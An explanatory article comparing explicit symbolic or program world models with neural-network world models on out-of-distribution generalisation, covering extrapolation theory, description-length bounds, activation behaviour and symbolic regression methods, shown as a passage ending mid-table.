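# Do simple explicit world models generalize out of distribution better than neural ones?

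## What are explicit and neural world models, and what counts as out of distribution?

A world model is a predictor. Given the present state of some system, and an action if someone is acting on it, the model returns the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $f$ is the world model. The system can be a ball, a warehouse, a web page or the atmosphere. The idea predates AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small working model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. Around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture applied the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. The term has since spread to video generators and robot controllers, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI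 Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the state-and-action definition above as standard.

An explicit world model is written in symbols that people can read and edit, such as equations, logical rules or program code. A neural world model is encoded in the learned weights of a neural network. The first question in choosing between them is which kind keeps predicting well in conditions unlike those in its training data. The second is whether requiring an AI agent to keep a readable world model would help people supervise it, and what the agent would lose. Zhang, Wald and colleagues connect these questions in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief of July 2026. They note that an error in a learned environment passes to every system that trains inside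 it and every decision that relies on it, often without any visible sign.

### A falling ball, three ways

Take a ball whose state is its height $y$ and its upward speed $v$, and let the action be an upward push $a$ (from a fan underneath, say). Newtonian mechanics gives the state a short time $\Delta t$ later:

$$y' = y + v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-g)\,\Delta t^2, \qquad v' = v + (a-g)\,\Delta t$$

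with $g = 9.81$ m/s². For a ball that starts from rest, with no push, this reduces to the schoolbook formula $y(t) = y_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$. The same model also fits in a ten-line program:

```
G = 9.81     # gravity, in metres per second squared
DT = 0.01    # length of one step, in seconds

def step(height, speed, push):
    accel = push - G
    height = height + speed * DT + 0.5 * accel * DT**2
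    speed = speed + accel * DT
    if height < 0:
        height, speed = 0.0, 0.0
    return height, speed
```

Unlike the equation, the program includes a rule for the floor. The rule is wrong for most balls because they bounce, but anyone who reads the ninth line can see the error and fix it.

A neural network for the ball takes in three numbers (height, speed, push). Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and bends the sums with a simple nonlinear function. After a few layers two numbers come out, the predicted height and speed. The weights start out random. To train them, one collects recorded transitions and computes the average squared miss,

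$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| f_\theta(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \right\|^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $s'_i$ is the state that really followed. One then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower $L$, moves every weight a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Gravity appears nowhere in the procedure. If the recordings cover only drops from under two metres, $L$ has no term for a drop from twenty, and the prediction there depends on the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning method prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well.

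Li, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *PISA Experiments*, ran a similar test on video. They further trained Open-Sora, an openly available video generator, on simulated clips of dropped objects to generate the fall from a single still image. For objects 1 to 3 metres from the camera, dropped from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, the generated landing time was off by 0.091 seconds. Outside those ranges, with distances up to 5 metres and heights up to 2.5 metres, the error grew to 0.187 seconds. That is a large error, since even a 2.5-metre drop takes only about 0.71 seconds. But the test doesn't clearly show whether the network has learned the law of gravity, because a single image doesn't determine how far away or how high an object is. The network has to estimate both from pixels, whereas the equation is given both numbers.

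All of these models can also predict more than one step ahead by taking each predicted state as the next input, which is called a rollout. The program above needs 64 steps to simulate a ball's fall from two metres. Errors carry forward too. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if each step goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, a rollout of $t$ steps stays exact with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^t$. At a 5% error rate, roughly 36% of 20-step rollouts stay exact. The formula treats steps as independent and counts a near miss as a failure, so it underrates models whose small errors would do no harm. Explicit models avoid the problem only where their rules are right. If $g$ is 1% too high in the program, a ball falling from rest is 5 centimetres too low after one second and 4.9 metres too low after ten.

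A prediction can also fail because the model has the wrong state, even when its law is correct. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, trained six video generators on swinging lamps. When one of them, Hunyuan, was given a single frame of a lamp released at 60 degrees, it left the lamp motionless in mid-air. When it was given two seconds of true video ending in the same pose, it continued the swing, and the period lengthened with the size of the swing, as a real pendulum's does.

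### Explicit, simple and correct

People often conflate these three properties. A model is explicit if it is written in symbols with meanings that a person could look up and edit, simple if it is short, and correct if it matches the world. One can measure a model's length as description length, the number of bits it takes to write the model down in a chosen language. A flight simulator with a million lines of code is explicit but not simple. The ball formula is explicit and simple, but it is badly wrong for a tennis ball dropped from a kilometre up. It predicts that the ball lands at 140 metres per second, when air resistance would hold a real one to a small fraction of that speed. A network with a dozen weights is far simpler than the flight simulator but is not explicit, because none of its weights has a meaning that a person could look up.

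Automatic checks make an explicit world model more likely to be correct, but they don't guarantee it. Schwoebel's team had language models write the rules of small invented worlds as code, and accepted a program only if it ran and respected certain conditions that must always hold. When a weak language model wrote the programs, all of them passed these checks, but none was right on every branch of the rules.

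A fourth term is "inspectable". A model is inspectable to the extent that a person, or a separate checking program, can read, query and test it. One person can read the ten-line program in a minute. Nobody reads a million-line simulator from end to end, but engineers can read any part of it and test the rest. People inspect a neural network almost entirely through queries and tests.

An explicit world model has a transition rule that a person can read; readable predictions are not enough. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models for agents built on large language models and divides them by where the prediction happens. In some, the language model itself predicts the next web page or terminal output. In others, it writes a program that makes the predictions. A person can read the predictions of both kinds, but only the program has a readable transition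 rule, so a language model that makes the predictions itself is a neural world model even though it answers in words.

### Where the structure comes from

The structure in a world model can come from three sources. People can supply it, as physicists did for the ball. A symbolic search can find it by trying many formulas (symbolic regression) or programs (program synthesis) and keeping those that fit the data. Or training can put it into a neural network's weights. Real systems mix these sources. An engineer may write down an equation and estimate the drag coefficient from data, and a language model that writes a simulator uses what it learned from human code.

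Origin matters because many comparisons between explicit and neural models are not between equals. The explicit model often starts with knowledge that the neural one has to learn. Schwoebel and colleagues measured how much this can distort a result, in an invented world of software projects with backlogs, debt and bugs. When a language model read the rules in plain English and turned them into code, the code answered every test question exactly, even with quantities ten times their usual size. Then the researchers withheld the rules and gave the language model and a small neural network the same 1,000 recorded transitions:

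| Method | What it received | Accuracy, usual quantities | Accuracy, tenfold quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from rules | The rules in English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Code from records | 1,000 transitions | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 1,000 transitions | 0.40 | 0.00 |

At the usual quantities, almost all of the code's advantage came from the rule text. At tenfold quantities, a real advantage remained, but it was less than half as large. These results come from one toy world with whole-number rules, which suit short programs especially well, so the exact figures probably don't generalize far. For any similar result, it is worth checking whether both sides had the rules, the variable names, clean measurements instead of pixels, and the same number of examples. Sometimes the neural side gets the extra information. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) gives its network the strength of gravity as an input,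 so the network doesn't have to infer it from motion.

### Four kinds of shift

Test cases are out of distribution (OOD) when they come from conditions that the training data did not sample. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates shifts where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same from shifts where that relation changes. For world models, four kinds of shift are worth distinguishing.

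| Shift | What differs from training | With the falling ball |
|---|---|---|
| Values outside the range | A quantity goes beyond the values in the data | Training on drops under 2 metres, a test at 20 |
| New combinations or longer sequences | Familiar parts meet in new ways, or there are more of them | Training on free falls and on pushes from the floor, a test with a push in mid-fall |
| Changed rules | The same state and action now lead somewhere else | Training on Earth, a test on the Moon |
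| New task in the same world | The goal, and so the choice of actions | Training on attempts to land the ball gently, a test on slamming it down |

Prediction outside the range of the training data is extrapolation. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated balls moving at constant speed, a very simple motion. For speeds and sizes within the training range, a model trained on 3 million clips had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the true videos. Outside the range, the error was 0.427. Whether a value counts as outside depends on the training values around it. In the team's collision tests, errors stayed small for speeds missing from the training data as long as training speeds surrounded them on all sides.

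To test new combinations, Kang and colleagues built scenes from a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, which gives 70 possible sets, and held out 10 of them. Human raters judged 67% of the model's videos for those 10 sets implausible when it had trained on 6 sets, and 10% when it had trained on 60. *ACWM-Phys* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the number and size of familiar objects. Its video model's error on moving pixels rose almost fivefold when a rope had a length absent from training, but did not rise when the number of cubes on a table was new. Both changes are OOD, yet the results differ so much that saying a model "fails out of distribution" is not very informative without specifying what changed.

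A different kind of shift occurs when the rules themselves change. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) formally defines this case as one where the task stays the same but, for at least one pair of state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states differ between training and test. No model can detect such a change from old data alone. A program that sets gravity to 9.81 m/s² is as wrong on the Moon as a network trained on Earth. A person can fix the program by editing one line, while the network needs new recordings unless gravity was one of its inputs from the start and varied in training.

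A new task can take a neural world model outside its training data even when the dynamics stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a new task changes the reward, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats separately from a change in the transitions. The goal is not an input to $f(s,a)$, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents reuse across goals as a reason to build world models. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on recordings of an expert pushing a block to a target, then tested them on a task that required steering around the block. In the recordings, an agent far from the block is nearly always heading towards it. The positions and movements in the new task are therefore familiar, but many combinations of them are rare. A network can do well in training by predicting what the expert usually does, while making only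 partial use of the action it receives.

Nam and colleagues tested eight such variants and found failures in every family of model they tried. Some of the failures came from misreading images, because networks given the true positions planned free movement as well as before or better. When the task involved contact with objects, networks failed even with the true positions, and prediction error often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand. So for a neural model, a new task is often a set of new combinations. Correct equations that people supplied would be unaffected, because they don't depend on which pushes were recorded. A formula that a search found in those recordings could still fail, because it was fitted only to those pushes.

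## Why might a short explicit rule extrapolate better than a neural network?

Recordings of balls dropped from under two metres fit endlessly many laws. Take the correct formula for the distance fallen after $t$ seconds and add one term:

$$d(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2 + c\,(t-t_1)(t-t_2)\cdots(t-t_n)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the times when someone measured the ball. The added term is zero at each of these times, so the formula fits the measurements equally well for every $c$. After two seconds, the ball has fallen about twenty metres, but the formula can give any answer, depending on $c$. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason. Anyone who expects short explicit rules to extrapolate well needs a reason from outside the data to set $c$ to zero.

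### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the early 1990s, extends the point to every learning method. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether breakfast will be tasty, going only by the mornings before. Each breakfast is either tasty or not, so there are eight possible histories. A prediction method is a table with one guess for every possible past, and there are 128 such tables (seven possible pasts, two guesses each). Every table, whether sensible (such as "expect more of the same") or perverse, makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, half of its guesses are wrong.

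The general theorem applies the same count on a larger scale. If all possible ways to label the cases are weighted equally, every method has an average expected error of one half on yes-or-no cases missing from its training data. Srebro, in *Computational and Statistical Learning Theory*, shows without this averaging that any method that has seen fewer than half of the possible cases has an expected error of at least a quarter on some true rule.

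Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a learning method that uses only data must have an inductive bias, and that this bias needs its own justification. They reject Wolpert's stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent, because it relies on giving equal weight to all histories, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, add that real data are very unlike a uniform draw from all possible data sets. Real data sets usually compress well, whereas almost all possible ones are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the data can reproduce them. This is a reason to try a bias towards short descriptions.

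### What a short description buys

Occam's razor is the old advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Description length turns it into arithmetic. In the textbook account by Li and Vitanyi (1997), the best hypothesis $h$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(h) + L(D \mid h)$$

where $L(h)$ is the description length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid h)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the hypothesis in hand. This sum is the length of a two-part code. Patterson (2001), in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a decision tree, a chain of questions that ends in a label. If the tree gets every label right, the second part costs nothing, and otherwise it only has to list the exceptions.

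Suppose the data are 10,000 yes-or-no outcomes. Listing them takes 10,000 bits. A 100-bit rule with 50 exceptions takes about 800, because 14 bits can specify each exception's position. A 900-bit rule with no exceptions ranks below it because its total is longer.

The two-part code picks a rule but gives no guarantee about its future errors. For rules that fit all their data there is one, which goes back to work by Anselm Blumer and colleagues in 1987. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule of $|h|$ bits that fits all of $m$ independent samples has an error rate on new samples of

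$$\text{error} \le \frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, proves the bound as follows. A rule whose true error rate is at least $\epsilon$ gets one random sample right with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, and all $m$ samples right with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most $2^{|h|}$ rules of $|h|$ bits, so the chance that at least one such rule of that length fits all $m$ samples is at most $2^{|h|}e^{-\epsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the bound.

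For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 and the bound is about 0.7%. A rule of 5,000 bits that fits the same samples gets a bound of 35%. (A world model predicts quantities, so here a prediction counts as wrong if it misses by more than some tolerance.)

The proof uses only the fact that there are few short rules, so it doesn't show that simple rules are more likely to be true. To illustrate this, Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$ for some prime $m$ up to the sample size. Most of these rules are enormously long and complicated, but there are so few of them that if one fits the data, its error rate is probably low, by the same argument. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, agree that the theorem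 doesn't show simple rules to be true. But they defend preferring short rules in practice, because someone who knows little about the target can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until the target is among them.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proof assumes that the training samples and the new ones come from the same distribution. A second law for the ball could be identical to the first except for a clause that halts the ball in mid-air once it has fallen two metres. If the clause adds 30 bits, the bound rises from 0.7% to 0.9%. Both laws fit all the drops under two metres, and both bounds hold for further drops under two metres, but neither bound applies to a drop of twenty metres. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes the assumption of a single distribution as a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption, and notes that a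 shift in distribution threatens any result that depends on it.

The samples must also be independent, but they rarely are for world models. Ten thousand video frames from a hundred drops contain much less information than ten thousand separate drops.

Extrapolation also requires assuming that the same mechanism holds outside the range of the data, including that effects negligible inside that range stay negligible beyond it. Air resistance hardly affects a two-metre drop but dominates a one-kilometre drop, so the assumption roughly holds at twenty metres and fails at a thousand. Data from short drops could not reveal this failure, however much we collected, unless the measurements were precise enough to detect the drag.

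If the premise holds, fitting a short formula inside the training range also determines its predictions outside it. The law $\tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ has one constant, $g$, which we can estimate from any drop. If the estimate is 1% too high, the predicted distance is 1% too high at both two metres and twenty. Fitting a neural network below two metres doesn't determine its predictions above, because many settings of the weights that agree below two metres disagree beyond it.

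### How networks behave far from their data

Far from the training data, a network's behaviour depends largely on its activation, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to a weighted sum of its inputs. Two common activations, tanh and the sigmoid, are S-shaped curves that level off at both ends. Another, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

As one input to a tanh network grows without limit, the sums in the first layer grow too, the units approach −1 or 1, and the later layers receive nearly constant values, so the output levels off. In a ReLU network, every unit eventually stays off or stays on. Units that are off contribute nothing, and the rest pass on straight lines, which add up to a straight line. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves both results for feedforward networks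 (those without loops) of any fixed size. These results are consistent with the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, because that theorem applies only to a bounded region.

These results describe behaviour far from the training data, but ReLU networks usually become inaccurate closer in too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained such networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The $R^2$ of the fit, which is 1 for a perfect line, was always above 0.99, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The team also proved, for two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and tiny training steps, that the slope approaches a constant at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin.

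Suppose a ReLU network learns to predict how far the ball has fallen at a given time, using data from falls of up to two metres. If its predictions continue beyond that range with the slope they have at the edge, 6.3 metres per second, it predicts a fall of 10.6 metres when the ball has actually fallen 20 metres. A tanh network's predictions level off instead, possibly not far above two metres.

How well a network extrapolates depends heavily on what it has to learn, however. Distance is a quadratic function of time, but the rule for a single step in free flight is linear in height, speed and push, apart from a constant. In the same idealised setting, Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough training data that surround the origin in all directions. In their experiments, the error outside the training data was small when the data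 met this condition, and much larger when one input never varied or some inputs were always negative. So although a network trained on the whole fall could not predict the twenty-metre drop, one trained on single steps, with varied pushes and motion both up and down, could in principle do so by applying its one-step prediction repeatedly.

Networks can also extrapolate a nonlinear function if their activation resembles it. Ziyin and colleagues trained a network with the activation $x + \sin^2 x$ on a stretch of a sine wave. It continued the wave beyond the data at the right frequency, though with a slightly wrong amplitude, while tanh and ReLU networks failed to continue it. Xu's team found that two-layer networks with quadratic activations extrapolated a quadratic, but four-layer ones did not, because each extra layer raises the degree of the polynomial. The successful networks extrapolated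 because they were built from functions that suited the target, even though their weights are no easier to read than those of any other network.

Neural networks have a better chance when predicting far ahead in time. A pendulum with little friction passes through much the same positions and speeds in its hundredth swing as in its first, so a step-by-step model can predict the hundredth without encountering an unfamiliar state. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that recurrent networks, run so that each prediction feeds the next, continued signals reasonably well beyond the training range, but only where the recent past reliably indicated what came next.

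### Do the theorems separate formulas from networks?

Dakhmouche and Gorji try to explain why physical laws extrapolate and neural networks do not. In one of their examples, a network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence badly, while the Navier–Stokes equations describe both. They measure a function's simplicity by the number of bits in a differential equation it satisfies (for the sine, $y'' + y = 0$) and offer two propositions.

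Proposition 1 is about models that add up building blocks. Suppose all the blocks, whatever their parameters, satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients. Then for any data set and any number $M$, there is a smooth curve that passes as close to the data as one likes but differs from every model in the family by more than $M$ somewhere.

This condition doesn't separate symbolic models from networks. The family of all cubic polynomials, which are symbolic, meets it because the fourth derivative of every cubic is zero. Ordinary sigmoid networks do not meet it. Sums of sigmoid curves can approximate any continuous function on an interval, so no single equation of this kind can hold for all of them. In a remark in the appendix, Dakhmouche and Gorji extend the argument to any family inside a "proper closed linear subspace", which roughly means that sums and multiples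 of its members cannot closely approximate some curves. That condition describes restricted families in general, including a network whose hidden layers are frozen, but not one in which training can adjust every weight.

The printed proof also has a gap. It allows a correction of at most $\epsilon/n$ at each of the $n$ data points, which is too little if the chosen curve starts far from the data. For cubics, the gap is easy to repair by drawing a smooth curve through the data and adding a tall enough bump where there are no data points, as the term with $c$ does above. The bump can sit between data points or beyond them, so the result isn't specifically about extrapolation either.

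Proposition 2 comes closer to identifying a real difference between rules and networks. It states that a tanh or sigmoid network satisfies a polynomial differential equation that also has constant solutions, and that the network's output approaches a constant exponentially fast. The existence of constant solutions doesn't show that the output flattens, since $y'' + y = 0$ has the constant solution $y = 0$ but is also satisfied by the sine, which oscillates forever. The flattening itself does matter, and it agrees with the theorem by Ziyin and colleagues. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove it only for inputs far beyond the training range, at a rate that depends on the weights, although their main text places it at the border of that range. For example, a unit that computes $\tanh(0.1x)$ has reached only 0.76 at $x = 10$, while its limit is 1.

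Their experiment compares a standard sigmoid network with a sum of sigmoid networks of different depths. It includes no symbolic model. These are the mean squared errors outside the training range:

| Target | Standard network | Mixed depths |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 in the shortest forecast window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 in the longest. The mixed network is also made of sigmoid units, so its output must eventually flatten too, and it can only improve predictions near the data. The experiment supports the idea that varied building blocks help a network, but it isn't evidence that formulas outperform networks.

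### A rule that is too short

A preference for short rules can also lead to the wrong law. The force that pulls a pendulum back to the vertical is $mg\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle of the swing. For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$ in radians, so the linear law $mg\theta$ is nearly right, and it is shorter. Suppose all the observations come from swings of up to 10 degrees. The table gives the force as a multiple of $mg$ under three laws, the third of which is the true one.

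| Law | 10° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0.1745 | 1.571 | 3.142 |
| $\theta - \theta^3/6$ | 0.1736 | 0.925 | −2.026 |
| $\sin\theta$ | 0.1736 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Within the data, the linear law is off by at most 0.5%, which an ordinary measurement could easily miss. At 90 degrees it overstates the force by 57%. It also gives the same period for every swing, but the real period at 90 degrees is 18% longer than for small swings. A ReLU network that continued from 10 degrees with the slope it had there would do little better, overstating the force at 90 degrees by 55%.

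More data would expose the error. Suppose the readings are spread evenly over the 10 degrees on either side, each has a random error of about 0.6% of the largest force, and writing "sin" takes 5 extra bits. Even with the best constant, the linear law then needs about 0.013 extra bits per reading for corrections, so the sine gives the shorter two-part code after roughly 400 readings. If the errors are ten times as large, it takes roughly 40,000. An AI agent that keeps the shortest model consistent with a handful of observations could easily stop at the linear law.

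Even then, the cubic in the second row is a close rival to the sine, differing from it by less than a thousandth of a percent at 10 degrees. At 90 degrees the cubic is 7.5% too low, and at 180 degrees, where the pendulum stands upright and the force is zero, it predicts a strong force in the wrong direction. Physicists trust the sine law at 180 degrees because they can derive it from the direction of gravity and the circular path of the weight. Data from ten-degree swings alone would not have given them that confidence.

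### Simple in which language?

Whether the cubic or the sine is simpler depends on the notation. The sine is simpler if "sin" is a single symbol, but the cubic is far shorter in a language that has only addition and multiplication, where the exact sine takes an infinite series. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that description length depends on the encoding in this way, and argue that the encoding also affects how easily a learner can find a rule.

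Parameter count is not a reliable measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg gives the example of the family $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has one parameter but, with the right $\alpha$, can reproduce any pattern of yes/no labels on arbitrarily large sets of points. Description length at least avoids this problem, since an $\alpha$ that encodes a thousand arbitrary labels takes about a thousand bits to specify.

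Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, is the usual attempt at a neutral measure of simplicity. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes it by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two. That constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it can be larger than the whole length of a law that takes only a hundred bits to write.

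Explicit models owe some of their strength to their vocabulary. Sines, exponentials and square roots have short names because scientists found them useful in many systems. A search that starts from these functions therefore draws on a good deal of existing knowledge about the world, but only tests outside the data used to fit the resulting formulas can show how often they hold.

### Networks have a simplicity bias too

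The number of weights in a neural network is a poor guide to its description length. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) applies the same kind of bound to networks, using the size of the compressed file in place of the length of a formula. For one image classifier with millions of weights, such a bound guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6% with 95% probability. Wilson also reports that, after training, larger networks often compress to smaller files than smaller networks do.

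He explains this with what he calls a soft inductive bias, which allows every solution but penalises the complicated ones. His example is a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that is heavier for higher powers of $x$. On three test problems, it matched or beat both a quadratic and the same polynomial without the penalty, at every size of training set. It behaves like a short formula when the data are simple and adds terms only when they help the fit.

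Goldblum and colleagues measured the bias toward simple sequences in language models. They listed number sequences that short arithmetic expressions generate, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$, and defined each sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest expression that generates it. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did. The bias comes partly from the architecture, since even GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple sequences of zeros and ones far more often than chance would.

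These findings weaken the claim that only explicit models favour simplicity, but they don't show that networks extrapolate well. Wilson's bound, like the one for formulas, covers only new samples from the same distribution as the training data, and Goldblum and colleagues treat failures on out-of-distribution test cases as a separate question. A plain ReLU network still extrapolates in a straight line outside its training data, even if its file compresses well.

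Goldblum and colleagues also describe a limit that a bias towards simplicity can't remove. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, performs a bounded amount of computation for each input. A three-line program with a loop can run for ten steps or ten million, and many short algorithms that would generalise well need to vary their number of steps in this way. On such problems, transformers tend to learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, but only until the text reaches the maximum length the model can take in. A language model can get past the limit by writing and running a program, in which case the program is the world model.

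## Do equations found by symbolic regression hold outside the data they were fitted to?

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of numbers, finding both the form of the equation and its constants. Ordinary regression estimates only the constants of a form chosen in advance, such as a straight line. When the formula predicts a system's next state or its rate of change, it is an explicit world model. Most published tests score single predictions rather than rollouts, so they measure whether the formula itself holds in new conditions.

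### How the searches work

Even short formulas are far too numerous to try one by one, so every method needs a way to decide what to try next.

PySR, a free program by the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer, uses evolutionary search (genetic programming). It starts with several populations of short random formulas. It repeatedly picks a few formulas, copies one of the best, and changes the copy at random, for example by swapping a plus sign for a multiplication sign or by replacing one part with a part of another formula. A numerical optimiser tunes the constants, and the copy replaces an older formula. Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, ran PySR with four populations of 200 formulas for 100 generations.

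Along the way PySR keeps the most accurate formula of each length. To choose among them, it can give each one a score for how much it improves on the next shorter one:

$$\text{score}_i = -\frac{\ln E_i - \ln E_{i-1}}{C_i - C_{i-1}}$$

Here $E_i$ is the error of formula $i$ and $C_i$ is its complexity, roughly the number of symbols in it. Suppose going from 5 symbols to 7 cuts the error by a factor of 100, and going from 7 to 11 only halves it. The scores are 2.3 and 0.17, so PySR returns the 7-symbol formula.

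SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, starts from a recording of a system over time. It estimates how fast each quantity is changing at every moment. It then builds a table $\Theta$ with one column for each term in a fixed library, such as $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $\sin x$, and looks for coefficients $\xi$ such that

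$$\dot{x} \approx \Theta(x, y)\,\xi$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$. A plain least-squares fit would give almost every term some small coefficient. SINDy sets the coefficients below a threshold to zero, fits the remaining ones again, and repeats until the list of surviving terms stops changing. The method is fast, but it can't find a law whose terms are missing from the library, and the list doesn't always end up short. When *LLM-PDESR* (2026) tried a relative of SINDy on five newly invented equations for quantities that vary in space and time, it produced chains of dozens of terms and missed the true structure.

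Other methods train a neural network to write formulas. Researchers generate millions of formulas, compute a table of numbers from each, and train a transformer to output the formula from the table. Given a new table, the transformer proposes a skeleton, which is a formula with blanks for the constants, and an optimiser fills in the blanks. *UniSymNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1.5 million generated formulas to train its system for problems with up to four variables. The network is used only to search for the formula, and the result is still a formula that a person can read.

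A large language model can also propose formulas, often as short programs, from the variable names and a description of the problem. An optimiser fits the constants, and the language model revises the formulas based on the errors. This lets the search draw on scientific knowledge, but the model may also simply reproduce an equation memorised from its training data.

### Three formulas for the same readings

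Suppose a chemist measures how fast an enzyme works at low concentrations of the substance it acts on. In suitable units, the true rate at concentration $x$ is $x/(1+x)$, and all the measurements are at concentrations between 0 and 1. The table compares this law with two other equations, with constants chosen to match it exactly at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1$.

| Formula | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
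|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/(1+x)$ (true) | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-4^{-x})$ | 0.195 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| $(5x-2x^2)/6$ | 0.188 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 | −25.0 |

Between 0 and 1, the exponential formula's error never exceeds about 1% of the largest reading, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. Its general form has two adjustable constants, as does the true law, so a preference for short formulas hardly helps to choose between them. At twice the fitted range the formula is 6% too low, and at ten times the range it is 27% too low, because it levels off at two thirds while the true rate approaches 1. A library containing only powers might give the quadratic, which fits nearly as well inside the range (within 3% of the largest reading) but soon predicts a negative rate beyond it.

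*Complex Equation Learner* (2026) treats a low error outside the training range as a practical sign that a search has found the true form. This is reasonable if the test extends far enough beyond that range. A test that stopped at twice the training range and tolerated errors of 10% would accept the exponential formula.

### Tests against neural networks

Li and colleagues compared UniSymNet, a symbolic regression method, with two standard learners, a neural network and a support vector regressor (a smooth curve-fitter), on intervals twice as long as those used in training. On the targets $x^{2/3}$ and $x^3+x^2+x$, every method fitted the training data, but the two standard learners did worse than the formulas outside that range. The longer intervals include the training intervals, so training had already covered about half of the test range.

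Morales and Sheppard (2025) ran a stricter test in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, where all the test inputs lay outside the training range, up to twice as far from zero. They used 13 equations, with 10,000 training points for each, and ran each method ten times. The neural baseline had three to five layers of 500 ReLU units and was tuned to fit the training data well.

Their own method, SeTGAP, works from that same network. It varies one input at a time, holds the others at several sets of fixed values, and records what the network predicts. A transformer proposes a skeleton for each input separately, and an evolutionary search merges the skeletons into one formula. These are the mean squared errors outside the range for five of the equations, along with the number of PySR runs that found the right form:

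| True equation | Network | PySR | PySR runs with right form | SeTGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin(x_0 e^{x_1})$ | 2.39 | under 0.000001 | 9 of 10 | 0.0004 |
| $\sin(x_0+x_1x_2)+e^{1.2x_3}$ | 92,900 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 1.02 |
| $\frac{x_0^4}{x_0^4+1}+\frac{x_1^4}{x_1^4+1}$ | 0.017 | 0.0003 | 0 of 10 | under 0.000001 |
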